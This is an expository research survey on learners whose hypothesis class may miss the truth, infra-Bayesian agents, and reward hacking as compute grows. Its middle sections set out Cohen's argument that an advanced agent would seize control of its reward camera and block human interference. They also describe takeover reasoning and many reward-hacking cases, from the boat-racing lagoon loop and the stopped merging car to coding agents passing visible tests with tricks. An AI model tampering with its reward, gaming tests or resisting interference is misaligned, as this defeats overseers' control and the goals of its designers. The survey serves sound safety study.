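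Computable approximations have the same gap. Suppose a smaller version considers only programs of up to 30 bits that run for at most a million steps. There are about two billion such programs, so running them one by one takes about 2 × 10^15 steps. The learner therefore exceeds the million-step limit by a factor of two billion, so its class excludes any environment that contains a copy of it. Raising the limits adds environments to the class but also makes the learner slower.

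### When the environment includes another learner

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use two players, Alice and Bob, to describe the general problem. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes it belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If it doesn't, Alice and Bob can't both learn well and both have correct assumptions about each other.

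Suppose Alice and Bob each show a coin, and Alice wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. Each thinks the other shows heads with a fixed probability and estimates it by counting. Alice therefore shows the side Bob has shown more often, and Bob shows the side Alice has shown less often. Neither is playing heads with a fixed probability, so both are misspecified. If they add counting strategies to their classes, the enlarged classes will still lack the best reply to someone who counts, which is to keep the same count and predict their next move.

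The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains the strategies of its own learners. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle as a tool for this problem. The oracle is an imaginary device that a program can call to check whether some program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that program also calls the oracle. It returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may return either answer at random.

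The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always says no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of answers consistent for all programs at once.

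An agent like AIXI can use such an oracle to choose its actions. The agent is then one of the programs that use the oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents with beliefs about that class.

However, the oracle is not computable. A program can approximate it more and more closely, but can't compute how close the approximation is. The agents also have to share one oracle, because two oracles could settle borderline cases differently. Even if its class contains the truth, an agent that explores too little may play badly forever. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the grain of truth problem as open.

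### A learner inside its world

Even without rivals, a real learner is part of the world it is trying to predict. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she doesn't have room for even one detailed, accurate model of it, let alone the whole collection of models that a Bayesian starts with.

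There is a partial way around this. A few laws and a simple starting state may describe a very large world, so a small learner might be able to write down the true hypothesis. But to predict everything with it, the learner would have to simulate the whole world, including itself, faster than events happen. The truth could then be in the class the learner can represent but outside its effective class.

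More reasoning can even make an agent's choices worse when the agent reasons about itself. In one example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that knows its own code can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof where x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

With a short search, the agent finds no such proof and takes the $10. With a long enough search, it proves that taking the $5 would get it $5 and taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that the proof exists, even though the reasoning looks circular. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant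 concede in their survey that the result depends on making $10 the default. Still, the agent had a complete description of its world from the start, and its mistake comes from extra compute.

### The hypothesis that reward is whatever the channel records

A complete class also contains hypotheses that designers might prefer a learner not to have. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would find and use any available way to seize and keep control of the key. A learner without the hypothesis would have no reason to look for such a way.

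*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument to any advanced agent that learns its goal from data. If we give the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases us, it may suppose that sending the reward was what pleased us, and "no observation can refute that".

Michael Cohen explains the argument in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit all the past data equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward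 will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
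4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. The agent's possible actions are rich enough to include some way of taking lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, including us, in any contest that it can win.

A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and gives the camera hypothesis a weight of 1%. To run a test, it gives up one step's reward, and if the camera hypothesis is true, it can earn 1 per step afterwards. With 1,000 steps left, the agent gives up 0.6 and gains an average of 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4. With five steps left, it gains an average of only 0.016. If the agent gave the camera hypothesis a weight of one in a million, the test would be worthwhile only with about 1.5 million or more steps left.

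The third assumption can therefore fail in practice. Cohen thinks it does for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games. Designers might try to create the same bias elsewhere by marking some rewards as invalid, for example by pressing a button whenever paper covers the camera. But "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" would also fit that data. Each exception makes the camera hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen wants researchers to study whether enough exceptions could make an agent ignore it.

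### Whether the agent would care about its reward

The main objection is that having a hypothesis about the reward is different from wanting the reward. Alex Turner argued in the post *Reward is not the optimization target* that training uses reward to select or strengthen behaviour, and that the resulting agent need not want reward or even know that it exists.

Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. These are good reasons to expect a capable agent to keep track of its score. But a tennis player can learn the rules of a new game by watching the scoreboard without thinking that repainting it counts as winning. This distinction doesn't apply to AIXI, because its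 formula defines its goal as the sum of the rewards it receives. A trained agent's goal depends on what training produced, and a larger hypothesis class doesn't determine that.

Critics also point to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left most men with little interest in donating to sperm banks. Cohen answers that evolution could only select on what actually happened, while a training program with a model of the world can also test an agent in imagined situations and correct it wherever it would miss out on reward. More compute does strengthen this argument, because it lets the program test the agent in more imagined situations.

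The podcast's hosts point out that taking over the world is hard in practice, and that many powerful groups have failed at it. Cohen accepts that a weaker agent would gain little from obvious tampering, because people would shut it down. He doesn't expect other AI systems to prevent a takeover by a stronger one, since the stronger system could offer them all maximum reward forever. His answer depends on the other systems caring about their reward channels in the same way.

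Cohen and colleagues (2021) propose a design that makes the true hypothesis harmless. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and optimizes only its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time the agent could affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward. They prove that the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world can't affect its reward, given a further assumption that they test empirically.

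The agent learns partly by handing some episodes over to a human mentor. The probability that it does so is proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a maximum of one. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it relies on the mentor less and less. Its rewards eventually match or exceed the mentor's. The proof requires the agent's classes to contain the true environment and the mentor's true strategy, which means the agent would need far too much compute to run. A practical version would therefore probably be misspecified again.

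### Hypotheses that leave details open

Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed the theory since 2020. The newcomer from the first section could suppose that at least 30% of the papayas at a stall taste good, without specifying which ones. That hypothesis can be true whether taste depends on orchards, weather or something else, so the newcomer's class can contain a true hypothesis even if it has no concept of an orchard.

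Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the plan for which this is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. Something the agent doesn't understand may change these probabilities before every pull.

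An ordinary Bayesian must choose a prior within these ranges. One who treats all values as equally likely compares the averages. The last column below shows an added variation in which arm 2 has a wider range but the same average.

| | Arm 1 (0.3 to 0.7) | Arm 2 (0.4 to 0.8) | Arm 2, wider (0.2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, for the Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worst case, for the infra-Bayesian | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

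Both agents choose arm 2 with the original ranges. With the wider range, the Bayesian still chooses arm 2, but the infra-Bayesian switches to arm 1, which guarantees 0.3. If the Bayesian's prior is right, the infra-Bayesian gets 0.1 less per pull on average than the Bayesian. In the rigged coin game, an agent that allowed for any outcome would value each bet at −$1 and refuse to play.

Updating also works differently. When an observation rules out some possible futures, a Bayesian ignores them, but an infra-Bayesian still counts the reward it would have expected in them. It adds that reward to a constant attached to each distribution, because the worst case for a plan depends on all the plan's branches. Without this step, an agent might choose a plan and then abandon it halfway, even though nothing unexpected had happened. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the rule reduces to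 ordinary Bayesian updating.

### What caution bought in experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems of this kind. On the two arms, it had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents. However, each classical agent was certain of one corner of the allowed ranges, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing in this test. It would have kept pulling arm 2 however often arm 1 gave a reward, because past rewards needn't predict the next one.

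In a second experiment, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the arm that rewarded more often also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull and runs of 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and planned for whichever kind of world was worse.

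| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian avoided the large losses of the Bayesian with a bad prior, but it did no better than the Bayesian with a good one. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm on 99 of the 100 pulls. The Bayesian did much better overall, because the rare risky worlds would add only about 6 to its average regret.

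This experiment provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because all the agents knew that traps were possible. The Bayesian agent that failed gave the truth too little weight, and its first catastrophe would have corrected that. Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

Another experiment used a game in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice. A clear box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 only if the predictor expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes gets $1 more than taking only that one. But an agent that reliably takes only the closed box earns more on average if the predictor is right over 55% of the time. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. However, it started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to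 learn that something was predicting its choice.

### How much compute partial hypotheses need

Kosoy and Pathak, whose paper appeared in October 2026, examine whether a learner can use partial hypotheses in a reasonable amount of time. In each round, their learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true partial hypothesis allows. The learner's regret after T rounds is

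T · V* − its expected total reward,

where V* is the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. This is a modest target. For the two arms with their original ranges, V* is 0.4, so a learner that earned 0.4 per pull would have no regret even if the other arm was paying 0.7.

Their positive result covers problems in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking an option to its average outcome. The learner keeps a region of the combinations it considers possible. It repeatedly plays the option with the best worst case in that region and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.

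Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of time. If the learner plays each option n times in a row, a surprising block can increase the regret by up to about n, while each of the other T/n blocks increases it by about √n. The total, roughly n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), giving regret of about T^(2/3). A refined version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which lowers the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can guarantee a slower rate of growth, and this one runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. The researchers credit the refinement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

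Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide a whole into shares) or if the options form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then can't find the best option in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. Compute therefore limits which partial hypotheses a learner can use, in addition to the limits on what it can represent.

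The theorem still needs a grain of truth, meaning that one of the partial hypotheses has to be correct. If arm 2 pays 20% of the time, an agent that is sure it pays at least 40% of the time gets no guarantee from the theorem. A hypothesis that allows anything is always correct, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

### When the rest of the world gets more compute too

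Kosoy and Pathak observe that realizability requires a learner to be more expressive than its environment. More compute can make the learner expressive enough if the environment stays the same. Once the newcomer can read crate labels and has a hypothesis about orchards, that gap is closed, because orchards don't change in response to what buyers believe.

Fruit sellers can adapt to how the newcomer chooses papayas. A seller who notices that the newcomer reads labels can switch them. The newcomer can then add a hypothesis about dishonest sellers, and the seller can start to predict when the newcomer will be suspicious. Extra compute helps the newcomer only until the seller has as much, and each improvement on one side gives the other something new to model. The newcomer might do better with a partial hypothesis, such as "at least 30% of these papayas are good, whatever the seller does", but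 that is useful only if something outside the contest, such as a market inspector, makes it true.

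## Judging whether a larger choice of strategies makes a flawed reward exploitable

The seller who switches crate labels profits from something the newcomer overlooked, and the designers of an AI system can be in the newcomer's position. They usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they train the system on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. Reward hacking is when the system raises that score in a way that fails or harms the real goal. The system can do this without any hypothesis about the world if it finds a strategy that happens to score well. More compute usually brings more strategies within reach, so a proxy that is harmless for a weak system may not be harmless for a strong one.

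### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. One of the colleagues was David Krueger, who had started the exchange about convergent rationality. Their definition compares the available strategies two at a time. A proxy is hackable if some strategy π scores higher than another strategy π′ on the proxy but lower on the true reward:

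J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The table shows three of the robot's possible plans, plus a fourth that involves a coin toss.

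| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 1 |
| Added: kitchen always, attic on a coin toss | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Among the first three plans, no plan beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward. The proxy ranks the attic above the kitchen, but the owner is indifferent between them, so following the proxy there can't make the owner worse off. No such reversal occurs among all eight combinations of rooms either, because any gain on the proxy is worth at least 1 to the owner and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

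Adding the fourth plan makes the proxy and the true reward disagree, even though neither reward function has changed. If the robot switches from that plan to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0.5 to 1 while the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

A cruder proxy that counts only the attic fails even without coin tosses. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. In this example, a proxy that ignores some rooms is safe for fixed plans as long as the ignored rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single room it counts.

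### Why enough strategies always leave an opening

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem in the coin-toss example is general. If the system can use every stochastic policy (a strategy that chooses its actions with some probability), a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either one of the two reward functions gives every strategy the same score, or both rank all strategies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both. A constant proxy is useless for training, and a proxy that ranks every strategy correctly has no flaw that matters here, so every useful but flawed proxy is hackable.

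The proof relies on a strategy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When a system can adjust those frequencies freely, some small adjustment will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction. For example, if the robot cleaned the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy would rise by 0.1 and the true reward would fall by 0.1. Smaller changes in the same proportions also work near the top of the proxy's ranking, so the problem remains even if the robot is limited to strategies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy. It also remains if the robot is limited to strategies that are nearly free of randomness.

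With a finite list of strategies, a useful but imperfect safe proxy always exists, provided the strategies don't all lie on one line when we plot each by how often it takes each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the original theorem. Two points always lie on one line, so the list needs at least three strategies. With only two, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these options is imperfect, useful and safe at once.

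Adding strategies can make a safe proxy hackable but never the reverse, because if the proxy and the true reward rank two strategies in opposite orders, they still do when the system gains a third. The true reward may still rise if the new strategy is good by both measures. A hackable proxy may also do no harm in practice. For example, the coin toss makes the attic-and-bedroom proxy hackable, but a robot that maximises this proxy cleans both rooms every time, which gives the owner a true reward of at least 2 out of a possible 3.

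Skalse and colleagues stress this limit. Their definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. It also counts strategies with a low proxy score and a very high true reward, such as solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict". The theorem establishes that a large enough choice of strategies contains a harmful change, but only experiments can show whether a system with more compute makes that change.

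### When the reward is right and the simulator is wrong

Even with a perfect reward, training can go wrong if the simulator differs from the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as the same kind of reversal, in which one strategy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. If the system can choose any stochastic policy, an imperfect simulator avoids such reversals only in the two cases that the theorem on rewards allows. For simulators, limiting the choice to a finite list of strategies doesn't guarantee that an imperfect one can be both useful and free of reversals.

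A weaker guarantee is available for short-term planning. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of any event at a single step, and let every step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two strategies by more than ε in both directions as long as the system's planning horizon is at most

H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ is 0.01 and the designers tolerate a disagreement of 1, the horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate, with δ at 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps, about nine times as far. The paper proves that this limit is tight.

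Engineers see such reversals when they move a robot's strategy from a simulator to the physical machine. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for reinforcement-learning research, reports that strategies exploited the simulator's inaccuracies in early experiments. Training directly on the robot avoids this because the robot learns from real physics, though real physics also includes much that the designers never considered.

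### Telling a built-in gap from a missed regularity

Stories about systems that exploit a flawed reward often conflate two situations. In one, the flaw is in the designers' own description of the task, so anyone who worked through its consequences could find the exploit. In the other, the exploit depends on a regularity of the environment that the designers had not taken into account. The test is whether the designers could have deduced the exploit from what they had already considered. As the examples of the chess novice and the air conditioner showed, more search can uncover the first kind of exploit but not the second.

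*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes and makes a similar distinction between gaming a training signal and breaking the intended constraints of an environment. One anecdote, about the computer game StarCraft II, includes both. The researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. The researchers could have predicted this, because regrowing shields are a standard rule of the game. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator, which nobody could have predicted from the game's rules.

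The test depends on evidence of what the designers had in mind, which can be hard to judge. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing. The reappearing targets were plainly visible in the game, but the researchers apparently hadn't taken them into account. Collections of such examples also leave out the many training runs in which nothing odd happened, so we can't tell from them how often exploits occur or whether compute makes them more common.

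### Circuits that used the laboratory around them

Some of the clearest examples of missed regularities come from experiments with very little computing power. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes using a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip. In each generation, a desktop PC loaded 50 candidates onto the chip one at a time and measured how much each one's output differed between the two tones. It kept the best candidate and replaced the other 49 with recombined and slightly altered copies of the better ones.

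The task looked nearly impossible because the circuit had no clock and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit performed perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32. Some of these had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

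No digital designer's model of the chip includes such effects, so Thompson's circuit used a missed regularity. The circuit did the job he wanted, so this wasn't reward hacking. He had deliberately left out the usual design constraints so that the search could use whatever physics the chip offered. As a result, the circuit depended on conditions nobody had specified. It worked across the roughly 10°C temperature range that occurred during the experiment, but made errors when he warmed or cooled the chip further. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

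Bird and Layzell describe a more instructive example of a search that went wrong in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors to oscillate steadily at 25 kHz. Rewarding only oscillation had failed because random circuits almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

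Some other circuits scored well without oscillating at all. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were stable enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. To score well, these circuits needed both the reward for noise, a flaw Layzell had knowingly accepted, and the radio signals, which he had overlooked.

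Other circuits depended on the laboratory in stranger ways. One set worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because in a simulation the experimenter decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. Their argument holds for radio waves, but programmers also put rules into simulators by accident.

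Neither search needed a capable learner. A genetic algorithm has no hypotheses about electronics and can't plan. Thompson's took two to three weeks, nearly all spent testing roughly 250,000 circuits for five seconds each. The strange circuits were among the possible bit strings from the start, and the searches found them by testing on real hardware, with a score that didn't depend on how a circuit worked. As Yudkowsky's remarks on algorithmic surprises would suggest, these results are poor evidence that exploiting unknown physics requires great intelligence. They also don't show whether a more capable system would do it more often.

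### Larger networks and nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made one of the first systematic attempts to measure how capability affects reward hacking. They used simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

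| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
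| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, the agent controls cars that join a busy highway from a slip road. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

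An example with invented numbers shows why this strategy raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 23.8. When the car merges, every car takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. When it stops, the other 20 take 40 seconds each, but if the stopped car takes half an hour, including its wait, the average time rises to about 124 seconds. One stationary car can lower the average speed only a little, but the
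longer it waits, the more it raises the average commute time, without limit.

By the test above, this is a built-in gap. The researchers chose average speed because it differs from commuting time, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on any fact about traffic that they had left out. The other four falls in true reward also come from built-in gaps, since Pan and colleagues wrote all nine flaws on purpose. Their results are evidence that a larger network can find a gap that a smaller one misses, but not that larger networks find regularities unknown to their designers.

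The experiments did produce one missed regularity. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded staying alive and not shooting, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues mention this only in passing and don't connect it to the size of the network.

Two of the five failures also look milder on inspection, because the system did well at something many people would want and failed on what the proxy left out. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the researchers included the political damage from restricting people before they could see any danger. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered patients' risk but used more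 insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the extra treatment cost more than it saved.

### Why four of the proxies stayed harmless

Riverraid's shooting penalty is the most informative of the harmless proxies. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, even though the penalty discouraged them from shooting enemies, which also earns points in the game. The skill that raised the proxy also raised the true reward. A larger choice of strategies makes a flawed proxy dangerous only if the strategies that score best on it neglect something else that matters.

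The list of harmless proxies might shrink with other kinds of compute. In a separate Riverraid test, again with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, the true reward also fell when the researchers let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Something similar happened to the cleaning robot, which became able to mislead its owner when it gained options between cleaning a room and not cleaning it.

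A proxy reward that has tracked the true reward so far may still be exploitable. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of the cases they examined, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation covers only the strategies an agent already uses, so a different strategy could still score well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. They also tested detectors that compared each network's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. The detector that did best on COVID-19 rated a problematic network as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, but the same detector managed only 57% on the traffic proxy that measured speed near the merge. Guessing would achieve 50%.

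The researchers chose the flaws, so five failures out of nine doesn't tell us how often proxies fail in practice. The networks were also tiny by today's standards. The trusted network in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect reward hacking to worsen as language models improve, but *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps, though never zero, in stronger coding models.

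### When physics exploits appeared in hide-and-seek

An experiment at OpenAI shows how late in training a missed regularity can surface. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps, but agents could move them and lock them in place.

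| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" it to the fort |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, but the seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their fort.

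Box surfing meets the test for a missed regularity, since the researchers had concluded that the seekers had no tools left. They could have deduced it from their code, but not from their understanding of the game. As with Thompson's circuit, the exploit served the stated goal, because the seekers did find the hiders. Other exploits went more clearly against the researchers' intentions. For example, hiders would run out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and Pan and colleagues note that without a penalty for leaving, they kept running. The final version of the game deducted 10 points for going too far outside.

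The long delay could mislead anyone who tests a system before releasing it. A team that stopped at 300 million games would have seen no new strategy for nearly 200 million games, and might reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning. The network stayed the same size throughout, so reaching the exploit took more training but not a larger network. The hiders also contributed by locking the ramps, which gave the seekers a reason to look for another way in. An agent training alone would not have had that reason.

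The amount of computation at each training step also mattered. Runs that used at least 32,000 pieces of experience per update reached the locked-ramp stage, and those with larger batches took less time. Runs that used 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size only up to that stage, so their results don't show how it affects box surfing. They think further training probably wouldn't add more stages, because the game as it stands allows only a limited range of strategies.

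## Measuring the effect of scale in current language models

Current language models are far larger than the networks Pan and colleagues trained, and they have learned a lot about tests, graders and computers before reinforcement learning begins. In 2026 several groups measured whether larger or more capable models hack their rewards more. Some found less hacking, some about the same amount, and one much more.

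### What a fair comparison requires

The cleanest design keeps the task and the reward fixed, changes one kind of compute, and scores every model on both the training reward and an independent measure of what the researchers want. It must also score the models before training, because otherwise a small model that can't do the task may look like one that has learned to cheat.

The result can still depend on what the researchers count. Suppose a small model and a large one each attempt 100 programming problems, and their reward depends on a few visible tests.

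| Outcome | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 20 | 60 |
| Passes the visible tests with a trick | 10 | 30 |
| Fails the visible tests | 70 | 10 |

The large model uses tricks three times as often as the small one, but tricks make up a third of each model's passing answers, so that share does not change with scale. If the visible tests were so lenient that every answer passed, the gap between visible and true scores would be 80 points for the small model and 40 for the large one, and scale would seem to reduce hacking. The 2026 studies use all three kinds of measure.

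### Smaller gaps in stronger coding models

*SpecBench* gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature by itself. Hidden tests checked combinations of those features, which the specification also required. The hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

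All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though never zero. Because the visible scores were so close to the maximum, the gap was almost the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests. The result is better evidence that stronger models write better software than that they are less inclined to cheat. The researchers also inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because it couldn't group results by a column from another table.

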